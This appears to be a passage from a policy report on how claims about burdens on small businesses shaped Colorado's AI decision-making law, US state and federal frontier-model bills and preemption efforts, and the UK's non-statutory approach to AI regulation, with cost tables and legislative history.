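Small deployers in Colorado still had to use reasonable care. They also had to tell people before using AI in a decision about them, explain an unfavourable result, correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. If they discovered that a system had discriminated, they had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. Colorado had mostly removed fixed costs and kept the duties whose cost depends on how many people a firm assesses.

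Developers got no exemption based on size. A 12-person firm selling hiring software would have had to document its product for every customer, publish a statement on its website and report known risks of discrimination, while many of its customers were exempt from the heaviest duties.

### A signature "with reservations"

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had built and sold internet companies, signed the law on 17 May 2024. In a letter to legislators, he called it a "complex compliance regime" with "narrow exceptions for small deployers" (Pluribus News, *Colorado Blazes Trail With AI Regulation Bill*) and urged them to improve it before it took effect in February 2026.

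Business groups wanted Colorado Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told him it could stop small businesses from using tools that helped them compete with larger rivals, and cited their fear of litigation. The litigation argument was weak, because only the attorney general could enforce the law and it gave consumers no new right to sue. Small developers had a stronger complaint. Logan Cerkovnik, the founder of Thumper AI, argued that the bill would amount to a ban on leasing open-source models, according to The Gazette. He may have overstated the effect, but companies like his had no exemption.

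In June 2024 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the law's main sponsor, promised to revise it. In a joint letter published by the State of Colorado (2024), they adopted much of the burden argument, warning of "prohibitively high costs" for home-grown businesses and of a patchwork of state laws that "hamstrings small technology firms". They said the revision would focus on developers of high-risk systems, not on smaller companies that use AI inside software they buy.

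The letter also promised a welcoming environment for early-stage companies. Many of those companies are developers, so moving the work from a business such as a garden centre to its software supplier would have added to the burden on some of the start-ups the letter was meant to reassure.

### From 50 employees to 500

In April 2025 Rodriguez introduced a revision. It would first have raised the threshold for the most demanding duties from 50 employees to 500, counted worldwide. The threshold would then have fallen in steps until April 2029, when only companies with fewer than 100 employees would still be exempt, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) also offered small developers relief from some disclosure duties. To qualify, a developer had to have raised less than $10 million from outside investors, earn less than $5 million in annual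 revenue and have been in business for less than five years. The bill also limited how many consequential decisions the developer's systems could make, so a small firm with a widely used product would not have qualified.

Technology executives still rejected the bill. Chris Erickson, co-founder of the venture capital firm Range Ventures, objected that the relief would shrink over time and leave fairly small companies with much of the work. Bryan Leach, head of the Denver technology company Ibotta, wrote that the bill "substantially heightens the costs and administrative burdens on small businesses". Leach had some grounds, since the bill would have required deployers to tell consumers more. But it also abolished the duty of reasonable care and exempted far more firms from the expensive duties, so it is hard to see how it would have left most small businesses worse off.

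Others saw it very differently. Vivek Krishnamurthy, a law professor who had served on the state's task force, thought the bill addressed all the concerns businesses had raised. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said industry had got "nearly all of the changes it wanted". Members of a local AI interest group mostly welcomed the relief for small companies, though many still found the law cumbersome.

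SB25-318 failed a week after it was introduced. At its only hearing, on 5 May, the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Rodriguez then moved to kill the bill, and the committee agreed by five votes to two, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025).

Leach had asked for a one-year delay of the original law for all companies, including large ones. Rodriguez came to believe that opponents who requested changes only wanted "to kill my policy", he told Axios (*Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session*, 2025). He had a stake in the dispute, and the firms did have specific objections, such as the breadth of the definitions. Even so, if the cost to small firms had been the main problem, a tenfold increase in the threshold should have won over more of the opponents, or at least started a negotiation about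 the higher threshold's expiry.

### The special session of August 2025

Polis recalled the legislature that August to fill a budget gap and added the AI law to the agenda. *Colorado's AI Act* (Simon, 2025) cites Axios Denver's finding that more than 100 companies and organisations had hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's new bill. Legislators had four AI bills to consider, one of which would have repealed the law.

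The widest size exemption came in a Republican bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). It would have exempted any business with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue. A lender with 240 employees and $500 million in revenue would therefore have been exempt, even though it would exceed the EU's financial ceiling for SMEs. The bill would also have limited the law to decisions about employment and public safety. A House committee rejected it by eight votes to four on the day it was introduced.

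The serious contest was between two other bills. Rodriguez's bill would have replaced risk assessments with disclosure. Within 30 days of turning someone down, a deployer would have had to list the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the decision. The rival House bill required much less disclosure and relied mainly on existing consumer protection and discrimination law. Polis's officials and technology groups praised the House bill.

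#### Who testified as a small business?

Most of the business witnesses at the Senate hearing on Rodriguez's bill represented associations. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists only a few who spoke for individual companies:

| Witness | Company | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Annette Quintana | Istonish | amend |
| Adams Price | Aptum Capital Advisors (also for the Colorado Technology Association) | amend |
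| Jon Nordmark | Iterate AI | amend |
| January Montano | January's Advisory Group | amend |

The list omits the companies' sizes. Nordmark and Quintana had both represented the Colorado Technology Association at the May hearing, so they were less independent of the organised lobby than they appear in the table.

Nordmark argued that the 2024 law burdened "small AI developers who must produce large volumes of documentation" and explain complex systems in plain language, according to Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of 'non-human' nature* (2025). Brittany Morris Saunders, who runs the Colorado Technology Association, called the list of 20 characteristics "technically infeasible and especially burdensome to small businesses". Adam Burrows of the Colorado Independent AI Coalition, a group of small companies, objected that the new bill broadened the definition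 of AI. Both comments appear in The Sum & Substance's *Special session opens with legislators advancing competing AI bills* (2025).

Nordmark described a real fixed cost, but Morris Saunders's claim about small businesses is less certain. If a system can't produce a reliable list of reasons, large companies can't meet the duty either. If it can, the developer builds that feature once and every deployer gets it with the software. Small developers would then bear the heaviest cost, while a small shop that rejects six applicants a year would have very little to do.

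#### A deal without the largest companies

For *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law*, Lima-Strong (2025) interviewed two Colorado Sun reporters who had covered the session, Taylor Dolven and Jesse Paul. Dolven went through the lobbying reports and counted 127 groups that had paid lobbyists. None stood out to Dolven as clearly "little tech", a common name for start-ups and smaller technology firms. The obvious names were companies such as Intuit, Salesforce and Airbnb. Paul said the Independent AI Coalition had hired one of the most powerful lobbyists at the Capitol, but it was unclear who was behind the group. Paul doubted that it was the largest companies, because they had their own lobbyists and were fighting with the coalition.

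According to Paul, the smaller technology companies had agreed on the outline of a deal with unions and consumer groups by Sunday night. The largest companies complained that negotiators had excluded them. The deal fell apart on Monday, mainly over joint and several liability, which would have let a victim of discrimination collect the whole award from either the developer or the deployer. Rodriguez blamed big technology companies for the collapse.

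Small firms had reason to dislike that rule too, since a 12-person developer could have had to pay for a mistake made mostly by a bank. But the brief agreement suggests that the small companies' representatives would have accepted terms that the largest companies would not. By the end, Dolven said, technology companies preferred to keep the original law and delay it.

Rodriguez replaced the text of the bill with a new start date, 30 June 2026. The House passed it 48 to 14 and the Senate 29 to 3, and nearly all the opponents were Democrats who objected to the delay, The Colorado Sun reported. The delay applied to companies of every size.

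### The 2026 law

Polis then set up a working group that met in private, on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Its members, who included unions, consumer groups and business associations, all accepted a draft in March 2026. Rodriguez introduced a nearly identical bill on 1 May, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

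Colorado's new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision. It removes the risk programmes and impact assessments. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) reports that it also removes the exemption for companies with fewer than 50 employees. The enrolled text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no exemption based on headcount or revenue.

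| Deployer's duty | 2024 law, 50 or more staff | 2024 law, under 50 staff and conditions met | 2026 law, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | yes | yes | no |
| Risk management programme | yes | no | no |
| Yearly impact assessment | yes | no | no |
| Website statement about systems in use | yes | no | no |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | yes | yes | no |
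| Notice that AI is involved | yes | yes | yes |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | yes | yes | yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | yes | yes | yes |
| Human review on appeal | if technically feasible | if technically feasible | if commercially reasonable |
| Compliance records for three years | impact assessments | no | yes |

Small deployers lost very little when the exemption ended, because it had lifted only three duties and none of the three still exists. The new law relieves the garden centre of the duty of reasonable care and the report to the attorney general, but adds some record-keeping. It relieves a supermarket chain with 100,000 employees of those two duties and also of the risk programme, the assessments and the website statement. The chain therefore saves far more work than the garden centre, and its job applicants lose far more protection. This law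 doesn't require the chain to check its hiring tool for bias in advance, though victims can still sue under the state's discrimination laws.

Small developers did better. The hiring-software firm still has to tell its customers about its product's uses, training data and limits, but it no longer has to give them everything they would need for an impact assessment or publish a statement about how it manages discrimination risks. This addresses part of Nordmark's complaint. Larger developers get the same relief, though it matters less to them.

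Some large companies also lost exemptions. Colorado's 2024 law treated certain banks and other federally regulated firms as compliant if they already followed equivalent rules. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that the new law drops those exemptions but lets lenders meet the disclosure duties with their existing federal credit notices if the notices contain what the state requires.

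Two liability provisions may help small firms without mentioning them. Courts must divide fault for discrimination between developer and deployer according to each one's share. The law also voids contract terms that make one side cover liability for the other's discrimination, so a large software supplier can't use its standard contract to make a small customer pay for the supplier's bias. This rule is narrower than the ban on unfair terms that the European Parliament failed to secure in 2023, but it protects companies of any size, including a big supplier whose customer has more bargaining power.

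#### Support from almost everyone

Nobody opposed the bill at its first hearing. Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026) reported that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce both supported it. The witness list in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) includes no company except the consultancy that had run the working group. Quintana, who had represented Istonish in August, spoke for the Colorado Technology Association.

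Cameron Onumah of the American Innovators Network, which sponsored the founders' roundtable in New York, made the most direct request on behalf of small firms. Companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, but this right expires in 2030. The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026) reports that Onumah asked legislators to make it permanent, especially for smaller developers whose products much larger companies use, while unions wanted to remove it. Legislators kept the 2030 expiry date.

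The burden argument helped keep the 2024 law open for revision, but by 2026 legislators faced other pressures too. Business leaders were upset that Palantir, a large software company, had left the state, a move that The Sum & Substance attributed to the AI law. A federal lawsuit then put the whole law in doubt.

### The lawsuit and the missing rules

Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 law in federal court, and the US Department of Justice joined the challenge. In April 2026 Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, Westword reported. The old law was due to take effect on 30 June, before its replacement on 1 January 2027, but Weiser had said he would not enforce it in the meantime. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the lawsuit could still delay the new law. In July, National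 Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) gave 1 January as the start date.

The attorney general must adopt rules by the day companies have to comply. The rules must clarify what a company has to tell someone it has turned down, and how correction and human review should work. If the office takes until the deadline, companies won't have the details before that day. That would be worst for small firms, which are less likely to have lawyers who can predict the rules. For the current budget year, legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law, assuming it would need two fifths of one extra employee.

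### Virginia, Texas and Connecticut

Virginia's legislature passed a comparable bill, HB 2094, in early 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March, arguing that it would most burden smaller firms and start-ups without large legal departments. He could have asked legislators for a size exemption or a longer phase-in, but the veto also spared large companies the bill's duties.

Texas replaced a broad bill that had a size exemption with a much narrower law. The first version, from late 2024, would have required impact assessments but exempted small businesses as the federal SBA defines them, which for software firms is far more generous than Colorado's limit of 50 employees. The law that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 dropped the assessments. It mainly bans certain intentional abuses, such as developing AI to discriminate unlawfully, and it creates a regulatory sandbox. Simon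 argues that violations are nearly impossible to prove. It would indeed be hard to prove that a company intended its hiring tool to discriminate if it had never tested the tool for bias.

Connecticut's Senate passed AI bills in 2024 and 2025, but neither passed the House. Governor Ned Lamont had threatened to block the 2024 bill. Cerkovnik, the Colorado founder, cited the threat in testimony and said that Lamont wanted protections for start-ups. Larger companies also had an interest in the outcome. Chamber of Progress, an industry coalition whose financial partners include Google and Meta, testified against both the Connecticut and the Colorado bills, according to The Colorado Sun (2024).

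## How did it shape US laws on frontier models and the case for federal preemption?

Colorado regulated firms that use AI to make decisions about people, and many of those firms are small. Laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, regulate the few companies that train them. Almost no small firm would have had duties under these laws, yet start-ups and their investors were among the loudest opponents. California and New York eventually reserved the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Politicians came to cite the burden on start-ups as one of their main reasons for preemption, in which a federal law would override state laws on the same subject.

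### SB 1047 and the $100 million line

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties on models is 10^25 operations, a tenth as many, with no minimum cost.

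Developers of covered models would have had to protect the models from theft, be able to shut them down, publish a safety protocol and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did $500 million of damage. The state attorney general could have held developers liable, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

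The drafters included the cost condition to exclude small companies' models, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. A company with $2 million in annual revenue would have had to spend the equivalent of 50 years of revenue on computing to meet it.

Start-ups still objected to the bill, and in June 2024 more than 100 founders signed a letter of opposition organised by Y Combinator, an investor in very young companies. They argued mainly that developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the law should punish people who misuse models, not people who build them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, also complained that the thresholds were arbitrary and could change. Wiener replied that the bill did not apply to anyone who spent less than $100 million on training a model. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, told start-ups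 that below the cost limits the law "does not apply to you, at all".

That is correct for the final text, but the founders had some reason to be wary. The supporters' own summary of an earlier version, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, lists "other models with similar capabilities" among those covered. Training gets cheaper every year, so a small company could eventually have matched a 2024 model for a fraction of the price, and that clause would have covered it.

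The founders also worried about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Many start-ups do this, and one that did enough of it to a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties. According to Orrick (2024), the July 2024 version set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations. The final text added the condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so the new minimum would have made no difference at first. But if computing became ten times cheaper, the same fine-tuning would cost $3 million and the start-up would stay outside the law. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but it could have adjusted the dollar amounts only for inflation.

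The thresholds did not protect start-ups from indirect effects. Developers still had to consider what other people might do with modified versions of their models, so a company that gave its models away might have stopped. Start-ups that build on free models would then have lost a cheap input, even though they had no duties themselves. The final text eased this problem by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. The worry was reasonable, but it concerned the supply of free models rather than the usual complaint that small firms can't afford to comply.

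### A veto for the opposite reason

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, since "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" (Newsom, 2024). He did not claim in the veto message that the bill would burden small firms.

Founders had feared that the bill would apply to them, while Governor Newsom objected that it did not cover models of the size they might build. Legislators could not have satisfied both, because lowering the thresholds to address Newsom's objection would have made the bill apply to the founders, as they had feared.

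Newsom also wanted the law to consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. Rules based on how a system is used reach far more small firms than SB 1047 would have. Colorado had adopted such a law four months earlier, and small developers there were already complaining about it.

### Two tiers in California and New York

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators said they wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also agreed with Newsom's objection but put off acting on it, accepting that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California may then need another law.

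SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which have used or plan to use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's model doesn't become one unless it uses that much computing itself. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year have extra duties. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

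| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer, revenue up to $500 million | Frontier developer, revenue over $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | yes | yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | yes | yes |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | yes | yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | no | yes |
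| Publish summaries of risk assessments | no | yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using models internally | no | yes |

The basic facts include a model's release date, languages and intended uses, most of which a company would put on its product page anyway. So a small frontier developer has very little to do unless something goes wrong.

SB 53 requires much less of the largest companies than SB 1047 would have. It drops the yearly outside audit, the shutdown requirement and the general duty of reasonable care. The 2024 bill had already exempted small firms from those duties, so removing them saved money only for large companies such as OpenAI and Google.

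New York's law went through a similar change. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act close to California's law. According to Davis Polk, the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also has two tiers.

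Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendments replaced a definition of large developers based on computing with California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The cut therefore most benefits companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the group the law's heaviest duties were meant for.

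A revenue threshold is easy to check but a poor measure of what a laboratory can afford. A company that has raised $2 billion and sold nothing faces the lighter duties. California's legislators wanted the upper tier to cover "well-resourced" developers, and they required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

### The case for Little Tech

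In July 2024 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, published a political programme for "Little Tech" that covers AI. Investor-backed lobbying groups have since adopted the label.

One argument is that lawmakers should regulate the use of AI and not its development. A general-purpose model can help write a wedding speech or a fraudulent email, and the person using it decides which. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal, with or without AI, so governments should enforce those laws. Rules on development cost a company money before it has anything to sell. A large company can cover that cost from existing profits, but a start-up has to use the money it raised to build its product.

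The small-business argument also applies to state laws. A start-up that sells software online may have customers in all 50 states within weeks. Google can assign lawyers to each state's law, while a start-up may not employ any. Little Tech's advocates would let states punish harmful conduct within their borders and leave rules about models to Congress. They present this as support for regulation, provided that Congress writes it and it covers the right things.

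Complying with different state laws is a real fixed cost. But the preference for regulating AI's use rather than its development is harder to defend on behalf of small firms, because most of them use AI or sell products built on it. A 12-person company that sells hiring software will never train a frontier model, so SB 53 doesn't affect it. Colorado's 2024 law, which regulated use, would have required the company to document its product for every customer.

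Advocates can answer that they want governments to enforce existing law on use, not add duties like Colorado's. This position is consistent, but it implies that neither development nor use needs many new rules, a much bigger claim than the slogan. Existing law also works mostly after harm has occurred. A court can compensate someone a lender unlawfully rejected, but compensation is little help after a biological attack. Some of the dangers SB 53 addresses, such as the theft of an unreleased model, arise before any customer has used the model.

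### From a moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws on AI, as part of a budget bill. Supporters argued that start-ups could not cope with 50 sets of rules. The moratorium applied to companies of every size, so it would have exempted the largest developers from those laws along with the start-ups. It set no federal standard to replace them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

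Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill, and failed again. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safety laws, credited the defeat to opposition from state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) also mentions criticism from both parties and from some governors.

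President Trump then acted without Congress, signing *Executive Order 14365* (2025) on 11 December. The order gives three reasons for overriding state laws. The first is that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". The others are that states force companies to put ideological bias into their models, with Colorado's law as the example, and that some states regulate beyond their borders.

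That is the order's only mention of start-ups, and none of its measures depends on a company's size. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. It also asked officials to draft a federal framework for Congress that would leave states free to regulate child safety, data centres and their own purchases of AI.

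An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still had to comply until a court or Congress decided otherwise. Bellan (2025) reported in *Trump's AI executive order promises 'one rulebook'* that legal experts and start-ups expected the order to prolong the uncertainty. The burden argument therefore applies to the remedy too, because a large company can follow a state law while challenging it in court, but a start-up has to decide whether to spend scarce money complying with a law that may not survive. The Justice Department joined the lawsuit against Colorado's law, but the company that had brought it was xAI, which is not a small business.

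### The federal bills of 2026

Several members of Congress published rival plans during 2026:

- In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had led the effort to remove the moratorium, released a draft that would override at least some state AI laws. On the same day House Democrats introduced a bill to protect states' right to pass them, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.
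- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws on AI development, but not on its use, for three years, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its rules for frontier models closely followed the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.
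- In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Congress has not passed any of these bills. The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and any bill not enacted when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. They think a federal standard is possible but don't expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

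The FRONTIER Act is the most useful of these proposals for testing the burden argument because it has exact size tiers. Its sponsors also used the argument to defend regulation. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and that the bill targeted a handful of companies, not start-ups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

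The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would classify frontier developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer is one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion, and a very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose safety incidents. Large ones would also need a risk framework and a yearly independent audit, and very large ones would need continuous assessment by a federally licensed verifier.

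The table below applies the three approaches to five invented companies. All but the hiring-software firm have spent more than $100 million training a model with over 10^26 operations.

| Company | Yearly revenue | AI spending over three years | SB 1047 | SB 53 and RAISE | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring-software firm | $2 million | under $1 million | none | none | none |
| Laboratory with no sales yet | $0 | $2 billion | full | basic | basic |
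| Laboratory with a first product | $100 million | $2 billion | full | basic | large |
| Established software company | $3 billion | $500 million | full | large | basic |
| Technology giant | $200 billion | $100 billion | full | large | very large |

A threshold that counts spending covers the laboratory with $100 million in sales, which can plainly afford an auditor. But a laboratory with no sales avoids the heavier duties however much it spends. The software company would also have fewer duties than under state law, although it is much richer than either laboratory. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so they could not extend the bill to cheaper models that turned out to be dangerous.

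### One federal standard or many size thresholds?

Preemption's effect on a small firm depends on which state laws Congress overrides. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets and says that states could still regulate how companies use AI. According to Trahan's office, the consumer group Public Knowledge had objected to broader preemption and endorsed the bill once the sponsors narrowed it.

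Replacing three state frontier laws with one federal frontier law would save the hiring-software firm nothing, because none of these laws would impose costs on it. The savings would go to companies that train frontier models. This kind of preemption would leave in place Colorado's law on automated decisions and the state privacy laws that Josh Schwartz complained about at the founders' roundtable in New York.

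Preempting state laws on how AI is used could help small firms more than preempting laws on frontier models. Suppose that ten states pass laws on hiring software. A company spends $20,000 to comply with the first and $5,000 on each of the others, because much of the work overlaps. A firm below a size threshold spends $1,000 per state to confirm that it is exempt. In this invented example, the company spends $65,000 in total and the exempt firm spends $10,000.

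| Company | Ten state laws | One equally strict federal law | Ten state laws with size exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm selling in ten states, $2 million revenue | $65,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Garden centre in one state | $20,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Company selling in ten states, $2 billion revenue | $65,000 | $20,000 | $65,000 |

The software firm saves 2.25% of its revenue from a single federal law and 2.75% from exemptions. The garden centre gains nothing from a federal law that is as strict as its own state's. The largest company can save money only through preemption, though $45,000 hardly matters at its size. It would gain much more if the federal law were also weaker than the state laws, which is what the White House sought when it called for a "minimally burdensome" standard.

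Size exemptions are less useful to start-ups that expect to grow. A firm that outgrows them must suddenly comply with all ten laws, at a cost of $65,000 in this example, and states can lower their thresholds at any time. Investors who expect fast growth will consider those future costs, so a founder with 12 employees may sincerely prefer a federal law that saves the company nothing this year. A federal law with its own size exemption would suit that founder best, since the company would have one threshold to watch instead of ten.

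## How did it shape UK policy?

Britain has no general AI law, and the small-business burden argument is part of the reason. In 2023 the Conservative government used the argument to defend leaving AI to existing regulators, which spared firms of every size new duties. Labour took office in 2024 with a plan to regulate only a handful of the largest developers. That plan has stalled, but concern about small firms' costs has played a much smaller part in the delay.

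### Principles without a statute

In March 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal statement of planned policy). It set out five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. Existing regulators, such as the one for medicines, would apply them within their own fields. The principles would have no legal force at first, but ministers expected to make regulators take account of them later, when Parliament had time.

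DSIT reported a warning from industry that incoherent regulation could harm competition by "causing a disproportionate amount of smaller businesses to leave the market". Officials added that small firms often can't afford both to comply with complex rules and to build new technology. Michelle Donelan (2023), the minister in charge, told Parliament in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* that rigid approaches in other countries risked "putting huge burdens on small business".

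But industry had warned about incoherent rules, which a country can have without an AI law. DSIT described a fictional company that uses AI to price insurance and might already have to follow data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law. Officials had counted at least 18 legal frameworks that affect AI. A single statute might have simplified this for a company with 12 staff, or it might have added another set of rules. The warning more directly supported another part of the white paper, a central team to coordinate the regulators. DSIT's main case against a statute was that it could hold back innovation and would adapt too slowly.

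### What officials calculated

The cost estimates behind the policy are in DSIT's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), which compares three ways of regulating AI.

| Option | Yearly net cost to business | Benefits counted over ten years | AI companies assumed to act | Companies using AI assumed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles only | £18.4 million | £35.9 million | 50% | 5% |
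| Principles, plus a duty on regulators to consider them | £29.7 million | £35.9 million | 80% | 10% |
| A central regulator and EU-style rules | £834.3 million | £56.7 million | 100% | 40% |

DSIT preferred principles with a duty on regulators, which would cost business about a twenty-eighth as much as EU-style rules. Much of that gap comes from two assumptions. Officials estimated what EU-style rules would cost each AI company, then assumed that complying with the lighter options would cost a tenth as much and that fewer companies would do anything to comply. Together, these assumptions put AI companies' compliance costs under the preferred option at 8% of the EU-style figure, and AI users' costs at 2.5%.

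The benefits are even less certain. Officials counted only the extra sales AI companies might make if the public trusted their products more. They judged that EU-style rules would benefit consumers most, partly by reducing harm, but they did not estimate the monetary value of that reduction. With benefits counted this way, strict rules could hardly have come out ahead.

#### Why there was no exemption

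British officials who plan new rules for business write a small and micro business assessment, in which they consider the effect on firms with fewer than 50 staff and whether to exempt them. Like the US Regulatory Flexibility Act, the procedure requires officials to consider relief but not to grant it. Some British rules have size exemptions. For example, employers with fewer than 250 staff don't have to publish their gender pay gap. But the basic duties in the Online Safety Act cover websites of any size.

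For AI, DSIT decided against an exemption. Officials wrote that headcount was a poor guide to the risk of an AI system, and pointed to small firms that work with the National Health Service, on the electricity grid and on self-driving vehicles. An exemption would also have covered 98.8% of companies in the digital sector. Officials also considered exempting firms with 50 to 249 staff and decided against it, partly because some of those firms develop foundation models.

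They did accept that the costs would fall unevenly. A companion report, the UK Government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, had faulted the EU's 2021 cost study for adding up total compliance costs, an approach that can't show whether small firms suffer more. DSIT's assessment gives a breakdown for AI companies under the preferred option:

| AI company | Direct cost per company in 2023 | Share of all AI companies' direct costs | Share of AI companies' revenue |
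|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 staff | £1,000 | 70% | 29% |
| 50 to 249 staff | £3,100 | 12% | 17% |
| 250 staff or more | £6,300 | 18% | 54% |

For each pound of revenue, small AI companies would pay about seven times as much as large ones. But a company with £2 million in revenue would pay only £1,000, or 0.05% of it. DSIT assumed that EU-style rules would cost about ten times as much, which gives roughly £10,000, or 0.5%. The 12-person provider of hiring software would pay far more than that under the actual AI Act, so £10,000 is presumably an average that includes many companies with no high-risk product.

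Officials overstated the disproportionate impact on small firms in one place. They cited as further evidence their estimate that small firms would bear 92% of the costs to companies that only use AI. But small firms make up 96% of that group (about 415,000 of 432,000), so the average small firm would pay about half as much as the average larger one. Small firms might still pay more relative to their revenue, but the 92% figure doesn't measure this.

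#### Does regulation keep small firms from using AI?

According to DSIT's assessment, 15% of firms with fewer than 50 staff used at least one AI technology in 2020, compared with 34% of medium-sized firms and 68% of large ones. Britain had no general AI rules at the time, and the EU had not yet proposed its Act, so AI laws can't have created the gap. Older laws such as the GDPR may have contributed, and small firms may also have lacked money, skilled staff or an obvious use for AI.

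Companies mentioned regulation as an obstacle, but often meant that they couldn't tell which rules applied. DSIT reported that businesses frequently cited uncertainty and a lack of clarity as barriers to developing and adopting AI. Similarly, before the 2026 amendments, more small European firms complained to the Commission about the AI Act's unclear scope than about a lack of resources. Clear guidance or a clear law would help with this problem, but having no law doesn't solve it.

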